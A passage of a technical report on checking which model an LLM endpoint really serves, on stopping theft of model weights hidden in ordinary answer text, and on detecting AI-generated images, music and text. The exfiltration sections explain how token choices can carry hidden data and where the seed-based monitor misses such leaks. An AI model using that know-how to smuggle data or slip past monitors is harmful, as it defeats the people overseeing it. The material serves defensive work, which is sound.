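Their own method, Token-DiFR, removes most of this freedom by also fixing the random choices. Many engines, including vLLM, choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can recompute them:

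1. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy, which gives the scores at every position in one pass.
2. It adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total.
3. If the endpoint returned a different token, it subtracts that token's total from the highest one.
4. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

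Some tokens differ even in honest runs because hardware and batching affect rounding. If the two best totals are 8.31 and 8.30, a tiny rounding difference can reverse them. A gap of 3 is much harder to explain by rounding. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. After 300 tokens, they could detect a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly (area under the ROC curve above 0.999). Detecting quantization of only the cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When they accepted several kinds of hardware as honest, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on one Qwen model.

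A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. The provider has to send these compressed activations as extra data. Activation-DiFR also doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens, so a provider could write any text and calculate matching activations afterwards.

| Method | What the checker needs | Main limit |
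|---|---|---|
| Attestation | suitable hardware and the provider's cooperation | physical attacks and bugs in approved software |
| MMD | answers from the endpoint and a trusted copy | slight changes and partial substitution |
| Cross-entropy | answers and the weights | a provider can adjust the temperature to match |
| Token-DiFR | answers, weights, seed and sampling code | rounding differences between machines |
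| Activation-DiFR | weights and activation data from the provider | does not check the choice of tokens |

A company that runs its own servers has everything Token-DiFR needs and should probably use it first. Outside customers can use it on open-weight models only if the host lets them set the seed or if they run the model at temperature zero, where the engine always picks the highest-scoring token.

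### Limits on outgoing traffic

The same checks can help to protect the weights from theft. An intruder on the serving machine can steal the weights directly, without using model extraction. One defence is to limit how much data the machine may send out. If the weights take up one terabyte, an intruder who can hide one gigabyte a day in the outgoing traffic needs about 1,000 days to steal them, and by then the model may have lost much of its value.

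The limit has to apply to all machines together, because 100 compromised servers, each sending a different gigabyte a day, could complete the theft in ten days. An intruder could also shrink the weights from 16 bits each to 4 before sending them, which would cut 1,000 days to 250 with some loss of quality.

A busy service cannot set a very low limit on outgoing data because it has to send answers to customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a service whose daily text output is about the same size as the model's weights. An intruder who could replace all of that text with weights would steal the model in about a day. Plain weights would look like gibberish, but the intruder can instead hide data in ordinary text. Where several tokens would fit, the choice between them can encode the data, such as "big" for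 0 and "large" for 1, and an accomplice who sent the prompt can decode the answer.

### How verification shrinks the hidden channel

Rinberg and colleagues propose that a gateway log every prompt, answer and seed, and that a separate trusted server recompute a random selection of the answers. If the server would accept any of *a* different tokens at some position, an intruder can hide at most log₂ *a* bits there, which is zero when only one token is acceptable.

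A free choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can carry about 17 bits. In a simplified version of their results, rounding leaves two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one at the rest. The average is then 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.1% of the original capacity. Their measured limit for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was higher, at just under 0.5%. The time needed for theft is

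days = size of the weights / (daily traffic × share that can carry hidden data).

If an intruder can use only 0.5% of one terabyte of daily traffic to smuggle out data, stealing one terabyte of weights takes 200 days instead of one. This assumes that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, cannot tamper with the logs or the checking server, and cannot predict which answers the server will check.

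False alarms are a bigger problem than these figures suggest. The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate below 1%, while its main text gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, an honest answer of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm at 0.01%, and a more than 99% chance at 1%. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token this classifier labels dangerous. The rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers.

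They instead combine evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and *λ* sets how much each answer counts. With *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. The monitor raises an alarm at 200, which four suspicious answers in a row would exceed. The full method averages seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch. On honest traffic, the chance of an alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic stays like the calibration data.

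The monitor detected every simulated intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can tamper only where the two best totals are nearly tied, but such tampering often worked. On one Qwen model, the monitor missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token in 250 answers. At four bytes of text per token and one terabyte of traffic a day, stealing one terabyte of weights at that rate would take almost three years. The defence does little to protect small secrets, since a 256-bit encryption key would leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens.

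### Costs, recognisable tests and legitimate updates

Recomputing a finished answer to check it takes less GPU time than writing it, because the GPU can process all the tokens in parallel. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 10 times. If a check takes a fifth as much GPU time as writing an answer and the company checks 1% of answers, checking adds 0.2% to the computing bill. At a million answers a day, the company would check 10,000, and if an intruder had altered 1% of all answers, about 100 of those checked would be altered ones. The separate, well-protected server may cost more than the computation. Mathematical proofs of correct computation would reduce the need to trust anyone, but one system cited by Karvonen and colleagues takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

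A dishonest provider may also recognise test queries and use the approved model only for those. Tests at temperature zero are easy to spot, and so is an account that sends the same 25 prompts ten times each. A company checking its own servers can avoid this by secretly choosing which answers to check after the servers have sent them. Customers can do much the same by setting a seed on every request and later recomputing a few randomly chosen answers. Without seeds, they can spread repeated prompts over several accounts and days, or use the rank-based test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint.

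Legitimate updates are harder to tell apart from tampering, because a new GPU type or system prompt can change answers just as much. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it flagged 61% of cases where the same model ran with a different reasoning effort, so an alarm is a reason to ask the provider questions before accusing it of swapping the model.

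A company can reduce such alarms by approving a set of configurations and flagging only answers that fit none of them, as Gao and colleagues did with the two precisions. After an update, it should recalibrate on a trusted machine rather than on live traffic. It can then compare each alarm with its deployment records and first investigate the alarms that no update explains. Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy, so they can only compare new answers with old ones. This can reveal a change, but they need the provider's records to find out whether it was intended.

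## How a discriminator tells real data from generated data

A discriminator looks for differences between the distributions of real and generated data. A customer makes the same kind of comparison when checking an endpoint's answers against those of a trusted copy, but a discriminator usually has to judge one item at a time. Much of the theory comes from GANs, which use a discriminator to help train a generator.

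### The GAN objective and the best discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator *G* turns random noise *z* into an item *G*(*z*), such as an image. The discriminator *D* gives each item a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over real items + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated items.

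The discriminator's training raises *V* and the generator's training lowers it, in alternating steps:

1. Take a batch of real items and a batch of generated ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise *V*.
3. Generate a new batch and adjust the generator's weights so that the discriminator rates it as more likely to be real.
4. Repeat with the new weights.

Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude output with near certainty, and small improvements in that output hardly change *V*. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training the generator to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) rather than to lower *V*, which gives it larger gradients at this stage.

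To find the best discriminator for a fixed generator, take a single possible item *x*. Suppose it occurs with probability *p_real*(*x*) in real data and *p_gen*(*x*) in the generator's output. Its contribution to *V* is

*p_real*(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p_gen*(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*)).

The slope with respect to *D*(*x*) is *p_real*(*x*)/*D*(*x*) − *p_gen*(*x*)/(1 − *D*(*x*)). Setting this to zero gives

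*D*(*x*) = *p_real*(*x*) / (*p_real*(*x*) + *p_gen*(*x*)).

If an item is three times as common in real data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator gives it a score of 0.75. As the generator improves, each item's probabilities in the real and generated data move closer together, and the score approaches one half. When the two probabilities are equal for every item, *V* is −log 4, the lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator.

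A score of one half does not prove that the generator is perfect, since a weak discriminator may also give scores near one half because it has learned very little. The formula assumes a discriminator of unlimited capacity that has finished training.

The formula also assumes equal numbers of real and generated items. Under that assumption, a *D*(*x*) of 0.02, which a product might display as "98% AI-generated", means that the item is 49 times as likely to come from the generator as from real data. If only 1% of items are generated, the probability that this item is generated falls to 49/(49 + 99), or 33%. Schnell (2026) warns in *Who Wrote This?* that such a percentage may not be a probability. It could be a rescaled score, or the share of sentences that look machine-written.

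### Why a GAN discriminator rarely recognises other generators

The *p_gen* in the formula describes the output of one generator. If neither the real data nor that generator would produce a certain image, training does not determine the discriminator's score for it. An image from a different generator may be of this kind and get almost any score. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) adds that a GAN discriminator may have overfitted to particular flaws in its own generator's output. And if GAN training has gone well, the discriminator can barely tell even that generator's images from real ones.

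Attempts to reuse these discriminators have had poor results. Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues, in *Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators*, found that the discriminators did not perform well on videos from unknown sources, even when several were used together.

In *CIPHER*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the discriminator from ProGAN, an older face generator, on real faces and on faces from a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. They tested the original and fine-tuned versions on nine sets of generated images, with three collections of real faces for comparison. The original version's average accuracy was 69%, 68% or 53%, depending on the collection of real faces. Fine-tuning lowered these figures to 45%, 66% and 40%, although guessing would score about 50%. The paper emphasises its best average F1 score, 74%, but a detector that flagged every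 image in a balanced test would score 67%. They used images of only 64 × 64 pixels, so a larger version might do better.

### How developers build stand-alone discriminators

A stand-alone discriminator does not have to train a generator, so its developers can choose the data and features that best suit detection. For images, the usual recipe is:

1. Collect real images and images from one or more generators.
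2. Run them through an encoder, a large pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features.
3. Keep the encoder frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, and train a small classifier on the features.
4. Test the result on images from generators that were absent from the training data.

The simplest classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total to a score. With 1,000 features it has 1,001 numbers to learn, which leaves little room to memorise one generator's quirks. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) proposed this approach after finding that networks trained in full for detection learned patterns specific to the generators they had seen. It took its features from the encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

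A frozen encoder does not remove every bias in the training data. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that CLIP's features group images mainly by subject. If most of the generated training images show cats and most of the real ones show dogs, a classifier can do well by recognising cats. One remedy is to collect real and generated images of the same subjects. Zhang and colleagues instead train a second network to recognise subjects and individual generators, while adjusting the detector's features to make that network fail. The two are trained against each other, as in a GAN, but here the purpose is to remove misleading clues. Trained on only 320 images, their detector was over 80% accurate on public datasets.

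More training data can make a detector worse. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) argues that training on thousands of generated images can bias a detector towards the flaws of the generators that made them. A detector using a frozen DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions, averaged 73.4% accuracy on a benchmark of images from unseen commercial generators.

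In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also detected images from the other diffusion models tested. The best detector added a LoRA adapter to DINOv3 and reached an average area under the ROC curve of 99.5%, which means that, on average, it had a 99.5% chance of scoring a random generated image as more suspicious than a random real one. This figure is not comparable with the 73.4%, because the test sets differed and a detector that ranks images almost perfectly can still misclassify many of them if its threshold is badly placed.

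Researchers disagree about which encoder to use and how much to adapt it. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) says that results now favour encoders trained only on images, and that studies of frozen encoders and studies of lightly adapted ones reach opposite conclusions. It adds that papers are often vague about how researchers chose which saved version of a detector to test. If a team uses the test data to make that choice, its reported accuracy will be higher than users can expect.

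*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) defends encoders trained with captions. Some web captions identify an image as AI-generated, so these encoders may already have learned something about how real and generated images differ. The paper's method sets the classifier's starting weights from text descriptions of both kinds of image. This raised average accuracy on nine sets of images from everyday use from 84.8% to 92.9% with one encoder, and from 81.4% to 98.5% with another. The encoders did not change, so their earlier disadvantage was partly due to how researchers had trained the classifier. A company choosing an encoder should therefore try more than one way of training the classifier.

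### RA-Det and small disturbances

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RA-Det*, use a different clue. They observed that when they slightly disturbed an image's pixels, the features of generated images moved further than those of real ones, with both CLIP and DINOv3. Their detector works as follows:

1. A frozen encoder calculates the image's features.
2. A small trained network adds a faint disturbance to the pixels, up to a fixed maximum.
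3. The encoder calculates the features of the disturbed image.
4. The detector measures how far the features moved and in which directions.
5. It combines this evidence with a score from the original features and another from the image's fine detail, which it isolates by subtracting a smoothed copy.

Part of the training widens the gap between the two kinds of image. If *s_real* and *s_gen* are the average similarities between features before and after the disturbance, the penalty is

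max(0, *s_gen* − *s_real* + 0.1).

With averages of 0.95 for real images and 0.90 for generated ones, the penalty is 0.05. It disappears once the gap reaches 0.1.

Wang and colleagues trained RA-Det on 360,000 real images and 360,000 ProGAN images, then tested it on ProGAN and 15 other generators or platforms. They report an average improvement of 7.81% over earlier detectors. RA-Det trained on the output of a single old GAN but transferred to many other generators, which suggests that the clue it uses is fairly general.

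Their explanation for the gap is less certain. They argue that generators partly memorise their training images, and that encoders are more sensitive to disturbances near those images. Their proof assumes this pattern of sensitivity and covers only random noise, whereas RA-Det learns its disturbance. The guaranteed gap also shrinks as a generator memorises less, eventually to nothing, so a future generator that memorises very little might show no gap.

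### The limit set by total variation distance

Better features cannot remove every error, because some items could have come from either source. The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are:

TV = ½ × sum over all items of |*p_real*(*x*) − *p_gen*(*x*)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no items in common. With equal numbers of real and generated items, the best detector always chooses the more likely source. Its accuracy is half the sum of the larger probability for each item. The larger of two numbers *a* and *b* is ½(*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|), and each distribution adds up to 1, so

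best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real items and the accuracy on generated ones.

Suppose a detector has one measurement of each item. The measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for real items and 1 for generated items. The best threshold is 0.5, half a standard deviation from each mean. About 69% of each group falls on the correct side, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is about 0.38. No other threshold or algorithm can do better with this measurement.

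Now suppose that the detector has 25 independent items, all from the same source, and averages their measurements. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√25 = 0.2, so the threshold is now 2.5 standard deviations from each mean:

| Independent items from one source | TV | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 9 | 0.87 | 93% |
| 25 | 0.99 | 99% |

### Whether detection is becoming impossible

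Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to argue that detecting generated text will become harder. They proved that the area under any detector's ROC curve is at most

½ + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can be at most 0.68. Its true positive rate also cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. Catching 90% of generated text while flagging 1% of human text therefore requires a TV of at least 0.89, which is a demanding condition for a short passage.

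The mathematics is sound, but the prediction depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with two small experiments. In the first, larger networks came closer to an artificial distribution of three-token sequences. In the second, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in web text with those in the output of four GPT-2 models. The larger models produced sequences closer to those in the web text.

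This is weak evidence about current models. Sorting words into five groups hides most of the differences between texts, so the true distances could be much larger than measured. A better model also does not have to write like an average person. Companies train chat models to be helpful and keep a consistent tone, which could make their text easier to recognise even as it improves. Watermarking deliberately increases the total variation distance (TV) between generated and human text.

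Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the same bound but apply it to several items at once. If the two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of independent items approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of items needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single items, so a detector needs about four times as many items when that distance halves. Their main example is a social media account, where an investigator can collect many posts.

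In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised the area under the ROC curve from 73% to 97%. If the classifier's scores followed normal distributions, as in the example above, a second independent passage would raise the area from 73% to only about 81%. Much of the gain probably had another cause, such as the single-passage classifier being far from optimal.

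The main weakness of the reply is that it assumes the samples are independent. Sentences in one essay share a topic and an author, so 25 sentences provide less evidence than 25 unrelated texts. If the measurements in the example with normal distributions had a pairwise correlation of 0.2, 25 items would give an accuracy of 85% instead of 99%, and no number of items would raise it above 87%. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to some kinds of dependent text, which require more samples. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) also adjusts for dependence between tokens. In one of its examples, a detector given 200 tokens would need about 1,100 to catch 80% of machine text at a false positive rate of 5%.

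Both sides also treat human writing as one known distribution, although people write in different styles. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university where 10% of students have a natural writing style within a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05 of an AI model's. A detector that catches 80% of AI text must flag at least 75% of these students' own work, or at least 7.5% of all honest essays. Garland chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them directly.

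Collecting more text can make this problem worse. Suppose one person's writing has a mean of 0.6 in the normal example, while other people's has a mean of 0. With the threshold at 0.5, a detector would flag this person 54% of the time based on a single text and 69% of the time based on the average of 25 texts. More text helps only if the detector compares it with the right human distribution, for example with earlier work that the person wrote under supervision.

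Schnell seems right that the two 2023 papers don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues' limit matters most for one short text by an unknown author, where a detector may never be accurate enough to support an accusation. Chakraborty and colleagues' result applies better to a large account or a purchased dataset, if most of the items come from one source. Neither paper shows how large the total variation (TV) distance is for today's models.

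No detector can have a balanced accuracy above (1 + TV)/2, so a detector with a true balanced accuracy of *a* shows that TV is at least 2*a* − 1. Garland points out that a detector performing no better than chance does not show that TV is small, because the detector may simply be bad.

### The classifier two-sample test

Sometimes a company needs to know only whether two collections differ, for example whether a supplier's "customer reviews" match genuine ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe how to test this with a classifier:

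1. Label the items in one collection 0 and those in the other 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the items set aside.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an accuracy at least that high.

If the real and generated data come from the same distribution, classifying each test item is like guessing a coin toss. With *n* test items, the accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). For 400 items, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% is 2.4 standard deviations above chance. Identical distributions would produce an accuracy at least that high less than 1% of the time.

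An accuracy of 56% is too low for judging single reviews, but it is good evidence that the collections differ. Smaller tests often miss a difference of this size. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 56% would reach significance at the 5% level about 78% of the time with 400 test items, but only about 33% of the time with 100. However, setting aside more items for testing leaves fewer for training, which may make the classifier less accurate.

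The calculation is valid only if the team doesn't use the test items to train or choose the classifier. If the team tries 20 classifiers and reports only the best, the chance that at least one reaches 56% by luck can be as high as about 15%. Near-copies of the same item in both the training and test sets also inflate the result.

A classifier can tell real data from generated data by detecting a difference that doesn't matter. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested GAN images using raw pixels, their classifiers were almost perfectly accurate no matter how good the images looked, because all the generated images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. They then used features from a network trained on natural photographs instead, which allowed them to rank the generators by quality. Differences in file format or image size could also make generated data easy to identify, so the company should remove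 them before running the test.

### Why medium complexity is easiest to detect

The kind of data also affects how easy detection is. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) studied this with 19 image datasets, from simple handwritten digits to varied colour photographs. They estimated each dataset's complexity by compressing it as PNG and dividing the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive images compress well, so they get a low value. Other compression programs ranked the datasets similarly.

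They trained the same type of diffusion model on each dataset, at 32 × 32 pixels, and then trained six discriminators to recognise its output. Four were small networks that used either the image's pixels or its frequencies. The other two used ResNet-18, a pretrained image network with about 11 million parameters. They trained only the last layer of one and every layer of the other.

Detection was easiest on datasets of medium complexity, where the generator made systematic mistakes that stood out against fairly regular data. The generator copied simple datasets almost perfectly and left few errors to find. On very complex datasets, the natural variety of the images hid its errors. Garland expects something similar with text, where a 500-word summary of a set article leaves students and AI models less room to differ than a personal reflection does.

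Complex data was hard to classify partly because the discriminators were small. Larger networks kept much of the accuracy that the small ones lost, and the fully retrained ResNet was nearly perfect on most datasets, with most of its remaining errors on simple data. A larger model may therefore help a company whose detector does badly on varied photographs, but it is less likely to help with very simple images, where there is little evidence that an image was generated.

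The "unwinnable" in the title refers to a proof about perfect generators. If a generator matches the real distribution exactly, no discriminator can do better than always choosing the more common class. This result follows from the TV limit, but it does not show that any generator will achieve an exact match. The experiments also favoured the discriminators, because each one was trained on output from the same generator it was later tested on.

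Aczel and colleagues also varied the image size on one dataset of medical scans. Most discriminators had fairly low accuracy at 32 × 32 pixels, but all had very high accuracy at 128 × 128, where the generator reproduced fine detail poorly. A platform that shrinks uploads before checking them may discard detail its discriminator needs, so it should first compare accuracy on the original and shrunken files.

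## Discriminators at work in data and content pipelines

Companies mainly use discriminators to screen uploads, filter training data and approve synthetic datasets, whose artificial records stand in for real ones.

| Use | What enters | What comes out | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening uploads | one track, image or text | a score or label for that item | a visible label, fewer recommendations, rejection or human review |
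| Filtering training data | each candidate item | a score for each item | keep it, drop it or send it to a reviewer |
| Approving synthetic data | a synthetic dataset and comparable real records | how often a discriminator can tell them apart | repair the generator, or go on to a privacy test |

The harm a mistake does depends on the use. A filter that drops one real photograph from a training set of a billion does almost no harm, but an upload screen that makes the same mistake labels someone's own work as fake.

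### How Deezer screens music

The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). When its detector flags a track, Deezer labels the album and automatically keeps the track out of recommendations and editorial playlists. It excluded more than 42 million tracks this way between January 2025 and August 2026. Before the end of 2026, it plans to let users hide generated music from their search results.

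Generated tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer pays no royalties on fraudulent streams.

The detector searches the audio for traces of the generator that people usually can't hear. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Deezer, explains where they come from. Most music generators expand a compressed representation into a full waveform in several steps, and each step leaves narrow peaks of energy at regularly spaced frequencies. The positions of the peaks depend on the generator's architecture, and they stayed the same when researchers trained one architecture on different music collections.

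An earlier detector from Deezer's researchers uses these peaks as follows:

1. It averages the strength of each frequency over the track.
2. It subtracts a smooth baseline, which leaves the narrow peaks.
3. It keeps the range from 5 to 16 kHz.
4. A simple classifier turns the remaining pattern into a score.

Deezer says its production detector, which is a separate system, misses about 2 in 1,000 generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 generated tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Nearly every flag would be correct, partly because half the tracks are generated.

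These are the company's own figures, and Deezer's *Detect AI music* uses the same false positive rate to sell the tool to others. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) tested the public research version, which caught 97% of tracks from the generator Suno and 88% from Udio, but only 33% from a collection covering nine other sources. It wrongly flagged 2% of real tracks from an archive of freely licensed music and 21% of real tracks from the web. The published rates imply that the 21% was 8 tracks out of 38, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. The production detector may do better, but the results show how much an error rate depends on the test music.

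Ordinary editing can also hide the peaks. If somebody speeds up a track by 10%, a peak at 8 kHz moves to 8.8 kHz and one at 11.2 kHz moves to about 12.3 kHz. On an ordinary frequency scale, the peaks move by different distances. On a logarithmic scale, they all move by the same distance, because

log(1.1*f*) = log *f* + log 1.1.

Dugelay and colleagues' detector slides a learned pattern along a logarithmic scale and uses the best match. They tested it on Suno tracks played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. With altered tracks in its training data, it had an F1 score of 0.986, compared with 0.675 for the older method. Like the older method, it has to learn each new generator's pattern from examples, though training takes under five minutes on a consumer graphics card.

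Dugelay and colleagues advise against automatic enforcement based only on scores. This advice has mattered more since July 2026, when Deezer announced that it would remove generated tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. If the detector wrongly flags a song by an unknown musician, Deezer stops recommending it, fewer people find it, and Deezer can then remove it if nobody streams it for six months. Deezer could reduce this risk by notifying the uploader and reviewing any objection before deleting the track.

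### Pangram and the screening of text

Pangram, a commercial detector, labels text as human, AI-generated or AI-assisted. Its developers train it on human texts paired with closely matching generated ones, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The pairing makes it harder for the detector to rely on subject matter alone.

The AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 to screen every submission to its position paper track. The conference rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review, according to Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*.

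Independent tests suggest that Pangram rarely accuses human authors. Nakajima and Mizuno gave it 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that it was the only detector in their comparison that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without losing its ability to detect AI text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the version available in June 2026:

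| Text | Passages | Pangram's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 495 | 0 |
| AI writing from a short, plain prompt | 297 | 0 |
| AI writing that imitates a particular author | 297 | 30 |
| Scientific passages among the imitations | 99 | 25 |

Finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, and the rate could be higher because the passages came from only 99 authors. The abstracts are stronger evidence, with an upper limit of 0.11%, but they are all published work from one journal, and people who write differently may face a higher rate.

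The way an institution uses the labels can also lead to false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, have low false positive rates when only the "AI" label counts as a positive, and higher rates when "mixed" counts too. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised the rate tenfold.

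Applicants often submit several essays, which gives the detector several chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of essays, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of an honest applicant's *k* essays is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If a detector has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each essay, an applicant who submits six essays has about a 3% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A university that treats one flagged essay as misconduct should therefore calculate its error rate per applicant.

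### Generator shift

Discriminators often lose accuracy on output from generators that were absent from their training data, a problem called generator shift.

To measure this, Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 human-written abstracts. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. The researchers trained detectors on different selections of the rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

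| Rewrites in the training data | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The model under test | median 99.9% |
| That model and the vendor's earlier ones | median 99.3% |
| Only the vendor's earlier models | at least 85% for 18 of 20 models, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| Only GPT-4 | at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI model |

Accuracy usually held up from one version to the next but collapsed at two transitions. A good result on the last five releases is therefore weak evidence about the next one. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three newest models also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A company that retrains only on recent output may stop detecting text from older models that people still use.

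Vocabulary explains much of the pattern. The researchers compared the word frequencies *P* and *Q* of two models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 if both models use every word equally often and 1 if they share no words. The larger it was, the worse detection transferred between the two models (rank correlation −0.85). A company could calculate it within hours of a release, as an early warning that its detector needs retraining.

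Collecting examples from every model does not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors together and flagged an abstract if any one detector did. This caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If each detector had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, the figure would have been 21% (1 − 0.99²³). A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The best compromise was to run the 23 detectors with stricter thresholds, which raised few false alarms and missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, so its low false positive rate is a poor guide to how much it catches.

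Detectors for images, video and audio show similar losses. Chandra and colleagues built Deepfake-Eval-2024 from suspected fakes that circulated online in 2024, while older benchmarks relied mostly on fakes that researchers had made or collected under controlled conditions. For leading open-source detectors, the area under the ROC curve was lower on Deepfake-Eval-2024 than on the older benchmarks by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A 50% drop from a near-perfect score of 1.0 leaves a detector at about the level of random guessing. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones but worse than human forensic analysts.

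In tests by Dugelay and colleagues, SpecTTTra, a detector of AI-generated music, had an area under the curve of 0.997 on an older version of Suno that it had trained on and 0.714 on Suno v5. On Oh's more varied collection, it had 0.299. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually gave real music a more suspicious score than generated music, so changing the threshold could not have fixed the problem.

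A platform should therefore measure accuracy on its own traffic. It can generate samples with each new model on the day of release and pass them through the same compression and resizing as real uploads. It should report accuracy for each generator separately, because an average would hide a sharp drop on one of them.

### Generated data in training sets

Generated items can also degrade the models that train on them. A model trained on a finite sample will miss some rare cases. If a phrase appears in one in 1,000 items, for example, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not containing it. A second model trained only on the first model's output can't learn what the first never produces.

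Variety shrinks too. Suppose each model in a series estimates the variance of some measurement from *n* items the previous model generated, using the simplest formula. On average, each step multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/*n*. With 100 items per step, only about 61% of the original variance remains after 50 steps. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in language models in 2024 and found that keeping 10% of the original human data in each round greatly reduced the damage.

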